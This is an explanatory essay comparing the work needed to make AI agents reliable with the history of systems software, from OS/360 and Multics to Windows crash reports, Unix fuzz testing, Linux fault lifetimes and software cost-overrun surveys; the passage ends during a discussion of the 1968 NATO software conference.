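# The engineering effort needed to make advanced AI reliable, compared with operating systems and other systems software

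## What reliability means and what the comparison claims

Systems software is the software that other programs run on: operating systems such as Windows and Linux, the compilers that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, file systems, and the programs inside telephone switches. Much of it is now very dependable, but making it so took far more time and work than its builders had planned. The usual example is IBM's OS/360, a mainframe operating system of the 1960s. Some engineers and AI researchers expect advanced AI to become dependable too, also after more time and work than planned. Advanced AI here mostly means large language models, which produce text and computer code, and the agents that companies build from them. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps.

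In its loose form the comparison is hard to test, because both "reliable" and "effort" cover several things that can come apart.

### Faults and failures

Engineers take much of their vocabulary for reliability from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system, which may or may not reach the user. A fault, or bug, is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. A fault that is producing no errors is dormant, and it can stay dormant for years.

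Binary search illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. The program finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. To find the middle, the usual version adds the positions of the two ends and divides by two. But an ordinary whole number in Java cannot exceed about 2.1 billion. If the sum goes over that limit, it wraps round to a negative number, and the program crashes when it looks for an item at a negative position. The line that adds the positions is the fault, the negative position is the error, and the crash is the failure. This can happen only with lists of about a billion items or more. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the fault was in Java's standard library, in code Bloch had written, for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same fault went unnoticed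 for two decades in a well-known textbook, whose author had proved the program correct and then tested it. The repair changes one line, so that the program finds the middle by adding half the distance between the ends to the lower position.

An AI counterpart is the hypothetical airline customer-service agent in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Given the same refund request five times under identical conditions, the agent approves it three times and refuses it twice. If the airline's policy allows the refund, the two refusals are failures, but nobody can trace them to a faulty line of code.

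It can also be unclear whether an agent has failed. In another of their scenarios, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The customer gets the right result, but the agent has broken a rule. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the specification, a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that did not adequately describe its job. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, prefer to define failure by its effect on the user. A writer who loses an article does not care whether the word processor had a bug, another program interfered or the manual was unclear. This definition is probably more workable for AI agents, which rarely come with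 a full specification.

### Reliability, robustness and availability

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of tasks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI framework from the US standards agency NIST, adopts a very similar definition from an international standard.

Reliability is a probability even for a conventional program, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Bloch's binary search, given the same oversized list and the same target, will crash on every run. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the uncertainty comes from how the program is used. Nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which faults remain, so nobody can say when an input will hit a fault. An agent adds another source of chance, since the same request can succeed once and fail five minutes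 later. Two agents can therefore both score 60% but differ in how predictable their failures are. One might always succeed on the same six tasks in ten, in which case its operator can learn which tasks to keep away from it. The other might succeed six times in ten on every task, so avoiding particular tasks would not help.

The stated conditions matter as much as the probability. Rabanser and colleagues list three assumptions behind the classical definition: an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and bounded operating conditions. They argue that none of these currently holds for agents, because users can ask for anything and the websites and tools around an agent keep changing. They therefore measure substitutes, such as consistency between runs, and find that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which capability improved rapidly. A single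 reliability percentage for an agent can be informative only if it comes with the list of tasks used to measure it.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from those it was built and tested for. A system can be highly reliable without being at all robust. Binary search worked on every list that anyone in the 1980s was likely to give it, but failed once lists grew large enough. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books the right flight when the customer asks to leave on "Friday morning" but the wrong one when a colleague writes "Friday AM". *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* makes the same distinction with a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive in cold rain. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations a system was trained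 or tested on and those in which it is used.

Availability is a system's readiness for service, measured as the share of time it is up or the share of requests it answers. A chatbot that always responds has high availability even if its answers are wrong.

### Counting in nines

Engineers express both reliability and availability in nines. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide to running large online services, explains that two nines is 99%, three nines is 99.9%, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. The downtime figures below follow Google's *Availability Table*.

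| Level | Nines | As reliability: failures per 10,000 tasks | As availability: downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 1,000 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | two | 100 | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | three | 10 | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | four | 1 | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | five | 0.1 | 5.26 minutes |

The number of nines a system needs depends on its job. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, but unacceptable working alone. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some nuclear protection systems must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is 99.99% reliability, or four nines. The usual target for the flight controls of civil airliners is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

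Availability figures for AI services are easy to find. On 26 August 2026, the status page of Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, showed 99.46% uptime over 90 days for the interface that other companies' software uses to reach those models, or nearly 12 hours of downtime. Uptime had improved from about 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of downtime, in the 90 days to late April, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). On 16 November Anthropic logged a 73-minute incident across its main services. Counted as full downtime, that incident alone exceeds what 99.99% availability allows in a year. By contrast, AT&T's telephone switches were down for less than two hours in 40 years in the record that Littlewood and Strigini cite, which is better than 99.999% availability.

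These numbers are a poor guide to the reliability of AI, though. The outages on a status page mostly come from servers, networks and login systems, which are conventional parts of the product. The numbers don't measure whether the refund decision was right.

### Written programs and trained models

A conventional program consists of instructions that people wrote. *AI is not software* describes how programmers decide in advance what the program should do in a set of cases, write tests for those cases, and treat any failed test as proof that the program is wrong. They change the program's behaviour by editing the source code and rebuilding it.

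A language model also starts with written code, but that code only defines the model's structure and a training procedure. The procedure runs through text and adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training on worked tasks and on ratings of the model's answers adjusts the numbers again. Nobody chooses the numbers individually, and nobody has read all the text. One widely used collection holds about 11 trillion words, which would take more than 85,000 years to read, according to *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*.

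Developers then wrap the model in ordinary software. In the airline example, this software would pass the customer's message to the model, look up the booking when the model's output calls for it, and perhaps block any refund above a set amount. A finished agent can therefore fail because of a line of code that somebody wrote, as binary search did, or because of the model's trained numbers, in which case developers can't trace the failure to a line of code.

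The contrast is only partial. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that many conventional systems were already too complex for any one person to understand completely, even in outline.

### Three kinds of effort

"It will take a huge effort" can mean at least three things. The first is labour, measured in person-years (ten people working for three years make thirty). The second is calendar time, the years between the first working version and a dependable one. The third is exposure, the hours of use or number of tasks a system must go through before its faults appear.

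The binary search fault took little labour to repair, just one changed line, but in Java's case the calendar time was about nine years. Its exposure included an untold number of searches through shorter lists, which revealed nothing because only a very long list could trigger the fault.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, testers who want 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once per 1,000 demands must watch it handle 4,600 demands in a row, typical of real use, without a failure. (A system that did fail once per 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of passing this test.) For one failure per 10,000 demands, they need 46,000. An online service with 2.5 million requests a day, Google's illustrative figure, handles that many in under half an hour. A safety system that acts a few times a year would never face that many in its working life, so its testers have to simulate the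 demands. For the online service, someone must also be able to tell whether each response was correct, which is easy when checking whether a page loaded but much harder when checking whether a refund decision was right.

Forecasts about AI often switch between these meanings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that unless people carefully limit where an AI system operates, a long tail of special cases will take decades to discover and fix, which is a claim about calendar time. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who spent five years at Tesla, also spoke of calendar time when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to get agents working properly. But he added that every additional nine takes the same amount of work, which sounds more like labour. By contrast, Google's engineers report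 that one step up in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before, counting extra machines and the features that engineers did not build meanwhile.

Any of these forecasts could be right in one sense and wrong in another. If Karpathy is right about the work per nine but the workforce grows tenfold, whether by hiring or by using AI programmers, his decade might shrink a good deal. Brooks could be right about decades even if labour became almost free, because a self-driving car's developers cannot hurry the next tornado. (They can simulate one, which helps to the extent that the simulation is accurate.)

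### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for expecting the same mistake with AI has four premises:

1. Systems software took much more work to make reliable than its builders expected.
2. The causes were general: they came from building large, new and complicated systems, and would have operated on other machines and under other managers.
3. Advanced AI shares those causes.
4. Nothing about AI offsets them, including the labour that AI itself can supply.

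If all four hold, people who plan for advanced AI the way the builders of systems software planned will also underestimate the work. How much this conclusion matters depends on how long someone expects the work to take. It is no objection to Karpathy's view, which already allows a decade, but it is a serious objection to a company's plan to have agents working unsupervised next year.

The historical premise is also about a gap between plan and outcome. A slow, expensive project supports it only if the project took longer or cost more than its builders predicted. The premise also requires that such overruns were common, since a few famous disasters could be misleading.

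Littlewood and Strigini suggest some general causes, none of which is specific to the 1960s. Designers use software for tasks that nobody has automated before, so they have little experience to learn from. They also take on harder tasks than older technology would have allowed, and the results are too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Digital systems also behave discontinuously. A bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a nine-tonne one, but a binary search that works on half a billion items can fail on two billion.

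The third premise is that the same causes operate in AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give it some support in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they maintain that the general engineering principles for dependable systems apply to AI just as they do to traditional software. However, shared principles do not show that the causes of trouble are equally strong in both. The fourth premise, that nothing offsets these causes, is the most vulnerable because a single large enough offset would refute it.

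Critics object to the comparison for opposite reasons. Some think it understates how hard it is to make AI reliable. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* argues that people have learned from ordinary software that engineers can find a bug by studying the code and that a fixed bug stays fixed, but that neither is true of a trained model. On this view, the comparison's conclusion still holds, but the history of operating systems gives at best a lower bound on the work.

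Others think AI will be easier to make reliable. Some argue that AI systems will do much of the testing and repair themselves, faster and on a larger scale than any team of programmers could. This is the most direct challenge to the fourth premise. Another argument is that reliability will come with capability, since a model that always gets the right answer is reliable by definition. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this argument and reject it for present models.

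## How operating systems were built and how long their faults lasted

Testing the premise that systems software took more work than its builders expected requires, for each system, a forecast made before the work and a record of what happened. Two systems of the 1960s have both: IBM's OS/360, and Multics, which MIT, General Electric and Bell Laboratories began in 1964. For Windows and Linux, forecasts matter less than the counts of crashes and faults that engineers have kept over many years.

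### OS/360: the plan and the cost

On 7 April 1964 IBM announced System/360, six computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. IBM's earlier machines were incompatible with one another, so a customer who outgrew one had to replace the software along with the computer. IBM planned one operating system for the whole family but ended up writing three more for the smaller models.

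Accounts differ on how much IBM expected to spend on programming for System/360. *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing*, from History of Computer Communications, gives a figure of $125 million in the internal plan that IBM's management accepted in January 1962, when the company was spending $10 million a year on programming. Boyer's *The 360 Revolution*, a history that IBM published, gives an original estimate of $30 to $40 million and a final cost of $500 million. That final cost is four times the first estimate and at least twelve times the second. The two estimates may come from different stages of planning or cover different amounts of software.

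Either ratio is consistent with the account of Frederick Brooks, who managed OS/360 during its design. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) wrote that the system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. He put the work of designing, building and documenting it at about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries.

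Boyer says IBM delivered the parts of OS/360 months behind schedule, but the system took longer to become reliable. IBM had promised the first computers for April 1965, and History of Computer Communications dates the first satisfactory, stable release of the operating system to 1968, about three years later. In a preface dated October 1974, Brooks called the system "now quite reliable". He gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell from his account how steadily it improved between 1968 and 1974.

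### Brooks's explanation

Brooks blamed missed schedules first on optimism. Programmers expect few difficulties because their medium offers almost no physical resistance, but their ideas contain mistakes. A schedule that assumes all will go well may hold for a single task, but a large system consists of many tasks, some of which must wait for others. If each of 20 tasks in a chain has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is about 12%.

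He also thought that programmers judged the work by the wrong kind of program, one that only has to work when its author runs it. A version that is general, tested and documented enough for anyone to use takes at least three times as much work. So does a version that fits with other programs in a larger system, because faults appear when separately tested parts interact. An operating system needs both, so it takes nine times as much work. These figures are a rule of thumb from experience, not measurements.

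Managers misjudged the time for testing more than for any other part of a project. In the projects Brooks examined, few managers had planned to spend half the schedule on testing, but most ended up doing so. Because testing comes last, many of these projects seemed to be on schedule until shortly before delivery.

IBM responded to the delays by adding people, which led Brooks to his best-known conclusion, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." His example is a job that should take three people four months, with a milestone each month. The team reaches the first milestone after two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. They need a month of training from one of the original three, which uses up three person-months. At the end of the third month, at least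 seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month. The manager must also divide the work again and allow for more testing, so the project finishes about as late as it would have with three people.

Communication adds to the problem. If everyone on a team of *n* people must coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 3 pairs for three people, 45 for ten and 499,500 for a thousand. Real projects have fewer because managers divide people into groups, and Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. The law also assumes that the original schedule was achievable. If it wasn't, the project would have been late with or without the extra people.

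Brooks estimated that the obvious alternative, a small team of excellent programmers, would have needed ten years to build OS/360. He assumed ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and a further sevenfold gain because a small team spends less time communicating. The large team was therefore not just a management mistake, since IBM had no quick way to build a system of that size. This supports the second premise, that the causes were general. But the evidence is one manager's judgement and his conversations with managers of other large projects, since nobody compared teams of different sizes by having each build OS/360.

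### The CIA's letter and the thousand errors

The CIA, a large customer, was still struggling with OS/360 in the summer of 1968. Its executive director sent IBM's president a note, dated 9 July, on why the agency's programming costs for System/360 kept rising after more than three years (*Letter to Mr. T. V. Learson from L. K. White*, 1968).

The note makes three complaints:

- New releases came too fast for the agency's programmers to absorb. They could not ignore them either, because each release corrected earlier errors and IBM soon stopped supporting old ones.
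- There was little evidence of quality control. IBM published many corrections at the same time as the release they were meant to correct, and customers had to apply them. Some errors were so obvious that almost any test would have caught them.
- Installing and checking each release cost too much. Over eight months this work had taken about five person-years and, on a conservative estimate, 250 hours of computer time.

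The agency put five person-years into keeping IBM's operating system running over eight months, which is the full-time work of seven or eight people. After release 9, described in the note as a "debacle", IBM promised a slower pace and new quality controls, but the agency found release 14 even worse. Its main computing centre had settled on release 11, with parts of releases 9, 12 and 13 patched in, because that seemed safer than anything newer.

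The CIA was an unusual customer. It ran an exceptionally wide range of programs, so it probably encountered faults that other customers missed, and it was bargaining with IBM for concessions such as free computer time. But White was describing a product IBM had been selling for years.

Histories of software often repeat that OS/360 had about 1,000 errors in every release. The figure comes from a NATO conference near Rome in October 1969, recorded in *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970). A participant named Hopkins gave the figure and said it seemed reasonably constant. Another, Schorr, replied that it seemed to be slowly increasing, but neither gave any data.

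Hopkins was unsure what the number measured. Users might not bother to report errors when a release was new and had many, or when the next release was about to introduce more. The count might also depend on how many field engineers there were to send in reports. He also repeated a theory that IBM kept new features in reserve and added a few whenever errors fell below 1,000, which seemed to be about as many as users would tolerate.

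The theory may have been half a joke, but it shows why a constant error count is hard to interpret. Boyer says the System/360 software grew from one million lines of code to ten million. If errors per release stayed at 1,000 while the code doubled, errors per line halved. IBM's programmers could have been getting better without customers noticing.

### Multics

Multics was a time-sharing system, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Its planners wanted it to run as continuously as the electricity and telephone networks, and they wanted its file system to be reliable enough that people would trust it with the only copies of their work. The design and system programming took roughly 150 person-years before Multics opened for general use in October 1969, according to Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen's *Multics* (1972).

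Van Vleck, a programmer on the project, recalls that after a demonstration on a simulator in March 1967, the team planned to have the system start up and run commands on the real machine within a few months, but didn't manage it until December. Each attempt to start the system ended in a crash, and someone had to find the cause, correct the program and make a new system tape before the team could try again and find out what else was wrong. The team could get only one run during the day. Extra programmers could have done little to speed up this kind of work.

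The bigger delay came from redesign. When the team joined its modules together, the system performed very differently from what they had expected, and they went through an extra phase of design. Corbató and colleagues blamed minor features that had caused much of the complexity, or an awkward division of work between modules, and rarely blamed bad coding. The same thing had happened with their previous system, CTSS, when a new file system turned out to be too slow, but they had treated it as an anomaly at the time.

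In *A Managerial View of the Multics System Development*, Corbató and Clingen reviewed why the project's schedules had slipped. The average age on the project was under 30, and most people had never done anything like it. Everyone seemed to assume that other people's parts would arrive in good order. The new hardware was late and unreliable. An outside company's compiler for the project's programming language never worked, and the project had no backup plan. When delays appeared, managers added programmers, who then competed for scarce computer time. Corbató and Clingen thought this had probably caused more delay in the long run.

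That sounds like Brooks's law at work in a second project, though the two accounts are not independent, since Brooks had compared conclusions with Corbató. Multics took a small fraction of the labour of OS/360, even allowing for the writers and clerks in IBM's figure, but it was also late, so an enormous workforce cannot fully explain the delays. Corbató and Clingen put more weight on how new the work was to the team. A design that others have already built is still research for people who have never built one. Corbató and Clingen also found that their estimates became more reliable as they gained experience.

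In 1972 Multics had about 500 registered users at MIT and ran 22 hours a day. It crashed between once and twice a day on average, from hardware failures, operators' mistakes and software faults that programmers had introduced while developing the system. These programmers installed five or ten new or changed modules every day. Two other sites ran Multics without developing it and had almost no failures traced to software.

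This is close to a natural experiment, and it suggests that much of the unreliability at MIT came from changing the system while people were using it. The comparison is rough, though, because the other sites may have had fewer users or less demanding work, and "almost no" doesn't give an exact rate.

Six years later the programmers had found a way to keep most of that disruption away from customers. Van Vleck and Clingen report in *The Multics System Programming Process* that a board of about ten senior programmers had to approve every change, even of one line, and a colleague then read the code. The change then ran on a system that many other projects used, where problems would show up quickly. Customers received a formal release only once or twice a year, and they reported high reliability. About 30 system programmers maintained about a million lines of code, and modified about two-thirds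 of the programs in 1977 alone.

The computer scientists Belady and Lehman predicted in 1971 that large systems would become harder to maintain as they evolved. Van Vleck and Clingen saw no sign of this in Multics, but they were describing their own work and acknowledged that their group might be too small for the effect to appear.

### Windows

Microsoft started work on Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, in late 1988. It promised the system for 1992 but released it in July 1993. Windows Vista had a longer delay. Microsoft first aimed to release it in 2003, restarted much of the work in 2004, and released it to business customers in late 2006.

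In January 2002, between those two releases, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing" and told them to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. He wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone, which is nearly what the planners of Multics had wanted in 1965. NT had been on sale for more than eight years when Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months so that its programmers could look for security faults.

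The best data on failures on customers' machines come from a service Microsoft started in 1999. When a program crashes, Windows offers to send a short report, and Microsoft's servers group the reports that seem to come from the same fault. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes the service after ten years and billions of reports.

A few faults cause a large share of crashes. When 9,000 Microsoft employees tried an early version of Office 2010, the 20 most common faults in a program accounted for 30% to 50% of its crash reports, according to the later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. Dealing with the most common faults first therefore makes early progress fast. One company that wrote a driver, the software that lets Windows control a device, dealt with its 20 most reported problems in 30 days. Within five months, its share of all crashes in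 the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%.

The rare faults are much harder to fix. Before releasing Vista, Microsoft's programmers used reports from test users to find and fix 5,000 faults that extensive automatic checking of the code had missed. The reporting service has also helped them find intermittent faults that date back to the original NT kernel.

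These figures don't show how the crash rate of a typical Windows computer changed from year to year. The closest they come is for Windows XP, where most kinds of driver caused fewer crashes each year from 2004 to 2006, relative to crashes from hardware failures. That is good evidence of improvement only if hardware kept failing at about the same rate, which Hunt and colleagues could not prove. The number of reports grew thirtyfold between 2003 and 2009, but that may only be because more computers were sending them.

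### Random input and the Unix utilities

Researchers have used random input as a simple test of Unix systems for more than thirty years. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) recounts that the test began after noise on a telephone line put stray characters into a remote login session and crashed the programs at the other end. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin then deliberately fed random characters, which they called "fuzz", to the utilities that come with Unix, such as text editors and sorting programs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or hung.

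The test needs no specification beyond the rule that a program should never crash or hang, but identifying a hang takes some judgement. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applies Miller's original tools to newer programs, with inputs of up to 100 megabytes. The main difficulty was telling a program that had hung from one that was waiting for more input or working through a huge file.

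Miller and different co-authors published these results for command-line utilities:

| Year | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Seven versions of Unix | 88 | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Commercial versions of Unix | about 80 | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux | about 80 | 9% |
| 2006 | Mac OS X | 135 | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 19% |

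The systems that Miller's group tested in both 1990 and 1995 had improved, but they still had many of the faults the group had reported in 1990. Mac OS X had the lowest failure rate, 7%, in 2006. All three systems in the 2020 study did worse, and Linux did slightly worse than it had in 1995, though all three still did better than the Unix versions of 1990. The programs and systems differ from study to study, so small changes mean little. But the 2020 rates of 12% to 19% are poor for small programs, many of them decades old, on a test that anyone could have run in the meantime.

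Random characters are not typical input, so this measures robustness rather than reliability. A utility that crashes on them may work perfectly in normal use, which may be why nobody had repaired it. The 2006 study also tested 30 graphical programs, most of them much newer than the utilities, and 22 crashed or hung.

### Faults in the Linux kernel

Every version of the Linux source code is public, so researchers can count its faults directly. Chou, Yang and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001). They wrote programs that search source code for particular kinds of mistake, such as taking a lock and never releasing it. They ran these programs on versions of the Linux kernel spanning about seven years. Some kinds of fault were three to seven times as common in drivers as in the rest of the kernel. The newest quarter of the files had up to twice the fault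 rate of the oldest quarter. Faults lasted 1.8 years on average before someone repaired them.

Palix, Thomas and colleagues repeated the study in *Faults in Linux: Ten Years Later* (2011), using versions released between late 2003 and early 2010. The kernel had more than doubled in size, but it had fewer faults per line. Drivers still contained the most faults because there was so much driver code, but their fault rate had dropped below that of some other parts, including the file systems.

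If the code doubles in size and the fault rate halves, the total number of faults stays the same, but users can still benefit. A computer loads only the drivers for its own devices, so faults in other drivers don't affect its user. The fault rate in the code a user runs therefore matters more to them than the total. Both studies also counted only the kinds of mistake that an automatic search can recognise, which leaves out most design errors.

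Linux developers often tag a repair with the change that introduced the fault, so the time between the two changes is the fault's lifetime. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, has since collected a much larger set of faults, from 125,183 tagged repairs going back to 2005. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years but the median was only 0.7, because a minority of faults lasted far longer than the rest. About 13.5% lasted more than five years, 4.2% lasted more than ten, and the oldest lasted 20.7.

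Faults that depend on the exact timing of two operations took longest to find, at 5.1 years on average. In August 2006, a developer's fix to the code that tracks network connections introduced another long-lived fault, which let the kernel count the same record twice and never free the memory. Running one particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes reproduced the problem, but apparently nobody did that until 2025, when another developer repaired the fault.

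Qu also found that developers are catching new faults sooner. Developers caught 69% of the faults introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 54% for 2018, 31% for 2014 and none for 2010. The 2010 figure is almost certainly an artefact. Developers only began using the tag regularly around 2013, so a fault from 2010 that someone repaired within a year would not appear in the data. This may also affect the 2014 figure somewhat. The rise from 54% to 69% is more believable, and Qu credits it partly to automatic testing tools, including one released in 2015 that feeds the kernel generated input, much as Miller's group did with the utilities.

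Even so, these lifetimes probably underestimate how long faults last overall, because only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix carry the tag, and faults that nobody has found yet aren't counted. AI systems found more very old faults in 2026. A long-lived fault did not necessarily do much harm, since many survive because they rarely cause a failure, a pattern that Edward Adams of IBM had documented by 1984.

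### How much of the delay was a choice

OS/360 and Multics took more work than their builders planned, but making them reliable may not have had to take so long, because the builders kept adding to the systems while they repaired them. In the Linux studies, new files had more faults than old ones, and the fault rate fell even as the kernel doubled in size. At the Multics sites where nobody was changing the system, software failures almost disappeared. If IBM had stopped adding to OS/360 in 1966 and only repaired it, customers would probably have had a stable release before 1968.

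IBM was not entirely free to do that, though. The CIA's programmers wanted fewer releases, but they also complained that many of the new features should have come sooner. An operating system also needs new drivers to run on new computers. Microsoft could put security first in 2002 partly because it already dominated its market, whereas IBM in 1965 was losing customers to rivals.

So the ten years from the announcement of OS/360 to Brooks calling it "quite reliable" are a better guide to how long reliability takes when a company keeps extending its product under competition than to how long a fixed system needs to mature. Anyone who uses them to forecast AI is assuming that AI companies will also keep extending their products. Multics in the late 1970s is a partial exception, since its programmers changed most of the system in a year and customers still found it dependable. They did this by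 reviewing every change and trying it out on their own users first, which the CIA had accused IBM of failing to do.

Leaving a system unchanged is not enough to make it reliable either. Most of the Unix utilities do much the same job as they did in 1990, but about one in eight still failed Miller's test on Linux in 2020. The network fault from 2006 survived in a part of the kernel that, according to Qu, developers had little reason to review because it seemed to work.

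## Whether late and faulty software was the rule

OS/360 and Multics may not be typical, since people write books about troubled projects and forget the ones that went smoothly. A fairer test is to compare managers' plans with the results across many projects. Researchers have done this since the 1980s, mostly for business software.

### Surveys of overruns

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002. They found that 60% to 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, and that the average overrun was probably 30% to 40%. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found an average overrun of 41% in Norway, with larger overruns on projects for public clients.

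None of the ten surveys used a random sample, and all but one of the reported response rates were below 50%. Most of the data came from managers describing their own projects, and they may have understated the overruns.

The projects were also small. In one American survey the average project cost $103,000, and a Dutch survey classed anything above 200 person-months as very large. OS/360 took 5,000 person-years, 300 times that threshold. In the Dutch survey, 55% of the very large projects overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects. The American survey found no such effect, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to projects as big as an operating system.

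The best-known figure, an average cost overrun of 189%, is much higher. The Standish Group, an American consultancy, reported it in 1994. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, could not establish what it meant. Standish described it in one place as an overrun of 189% and in another as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. Standish had also asked executives to share "failure stories", and it left the projects it classed as successful out of the average. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked about the method, Standish replied that explaining it would be like giving away its business.

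Jørgensen and Moløkken don't claim to have proved the number wrong. But three reviewed surveys from about the same period, which are much better evidence, gave overruns of 33% or 34%. The inflated figure also did some harm, because a report on one project used it to excuse a 146% overrun as below the industry average.

Overruns can also be common when estimators are not optimistic. Suppose three companies bidding for a job estimate 80, 100 and 120 person-months, and the job will take 100. Their average is right, but the client picks the lowest bid and the project overruns by 25%. Jørgensen argues in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* that people have neglected this cause, which can operate wherever someone chooses between proposals partly on cost. Brooks blamed programmers' optimism, but approved plans may be optimistic partly because low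 estimates are more likely to be approved. Under either explanation, someone who sees only the approved plan should expect an overrun.

### The heavy tail

An average of 30% or 40% also doesn't show how unevenly overruns are distributed. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares the actual and estimated costs of 4,677 business and government projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects overran enormously. The worst had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

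About 11% of the projects cost more than twice their estimate. To these Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve on which extreme values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. If *X* is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, their fit implies:

P(*X* > *x*, given that *X* > 2) = (*x*/2)^−1.3

Of the projects that more than double their budget, about 41% exceed four times the budget and about 5% exceed twenty times. The average cost across the whole group is about 8.7 times the budget. If every other project in the sample had come in exactly on budget, the mean cost would still have been 1.8 times the budget.

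The tail therefore matters more to a forecaster than the average. Adding 80% to every budget would be too much for most projects and far too little for those with large overruns. Large overruns also tend to keep growing. On the fitted curve, a project that passes twice its estimate has an even chance of ending above 3.4 times the estimate, and one that passes ten times has an even chance of ending above 17 times.

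Experience is also a poor guide, because the expected maximum overrun grows about sixfold when the number of projects grows tenfold. A manager who has seen twenty projects has probably never seen a really bad overrun. A company with hundreds of projects may be able to absorb one, but someone forecasting a single large effort, such as making AI agents dependable, has no other projects to offset it.

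Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between parts, since trouble in one part causes trouble in those that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, of which about half had no connections and one affected 75 others. A problem in a random component spread along the connections, and total costs followed a power law much like the one seen in real projects. This fits Brooks's observation that faults appear when separately tested parts interact. But they chose the connections themselves, allowed a single component to overrun by up to 280 times, and did not test the mechanism on real projects, so the simulation shows only that connections could produce such a tail.

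The record was probably worse than the data suggest, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers contacted shared their data, and cancelled projects are missing. But *Government IT projects*, a study of 54 Danish projects completed between 2011 and 2020, reports much smaller overruns than earlier work, though its sample is too small to show much about very large, rare overruns. A large overrun may also pay for a larger product. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a project with a large overrun has almost always changed its design since the first cost estimate.

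A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that Flyvbjerg and colleagues count the cost of delivering software but not of maintaining it. By their measure, a project that delivers faulty software on budget is a success, even if its programmers then spend three years repairing it. The base rates show that moderate overruns were common and extreme ones were a real risk, but they don't measure how often software took longer than expected to become reliable.

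### The dispute over the software crisis

To show that software in general was in trouble, histories of computing usually cite a conference that NATO's science committee held in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. About 60 people attended. In the standard account, they came from every part of the industry, discovered that they all had the same problems and declared a "software crisis".

In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, Haigh (2010) thinks this account is badly misleading. Of the 53 full participants, 28 had contributed to Algol, a programming language designed mainly by academic researchers, or to work based on it. Nobody there managed programming for a bank, an insurer or a manufacturer, although such firms employed most of the world's programmers. The participants discussed OS/360 more than any other software, but apparently none had worked on it, except some who had worked on a programming language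 for it.

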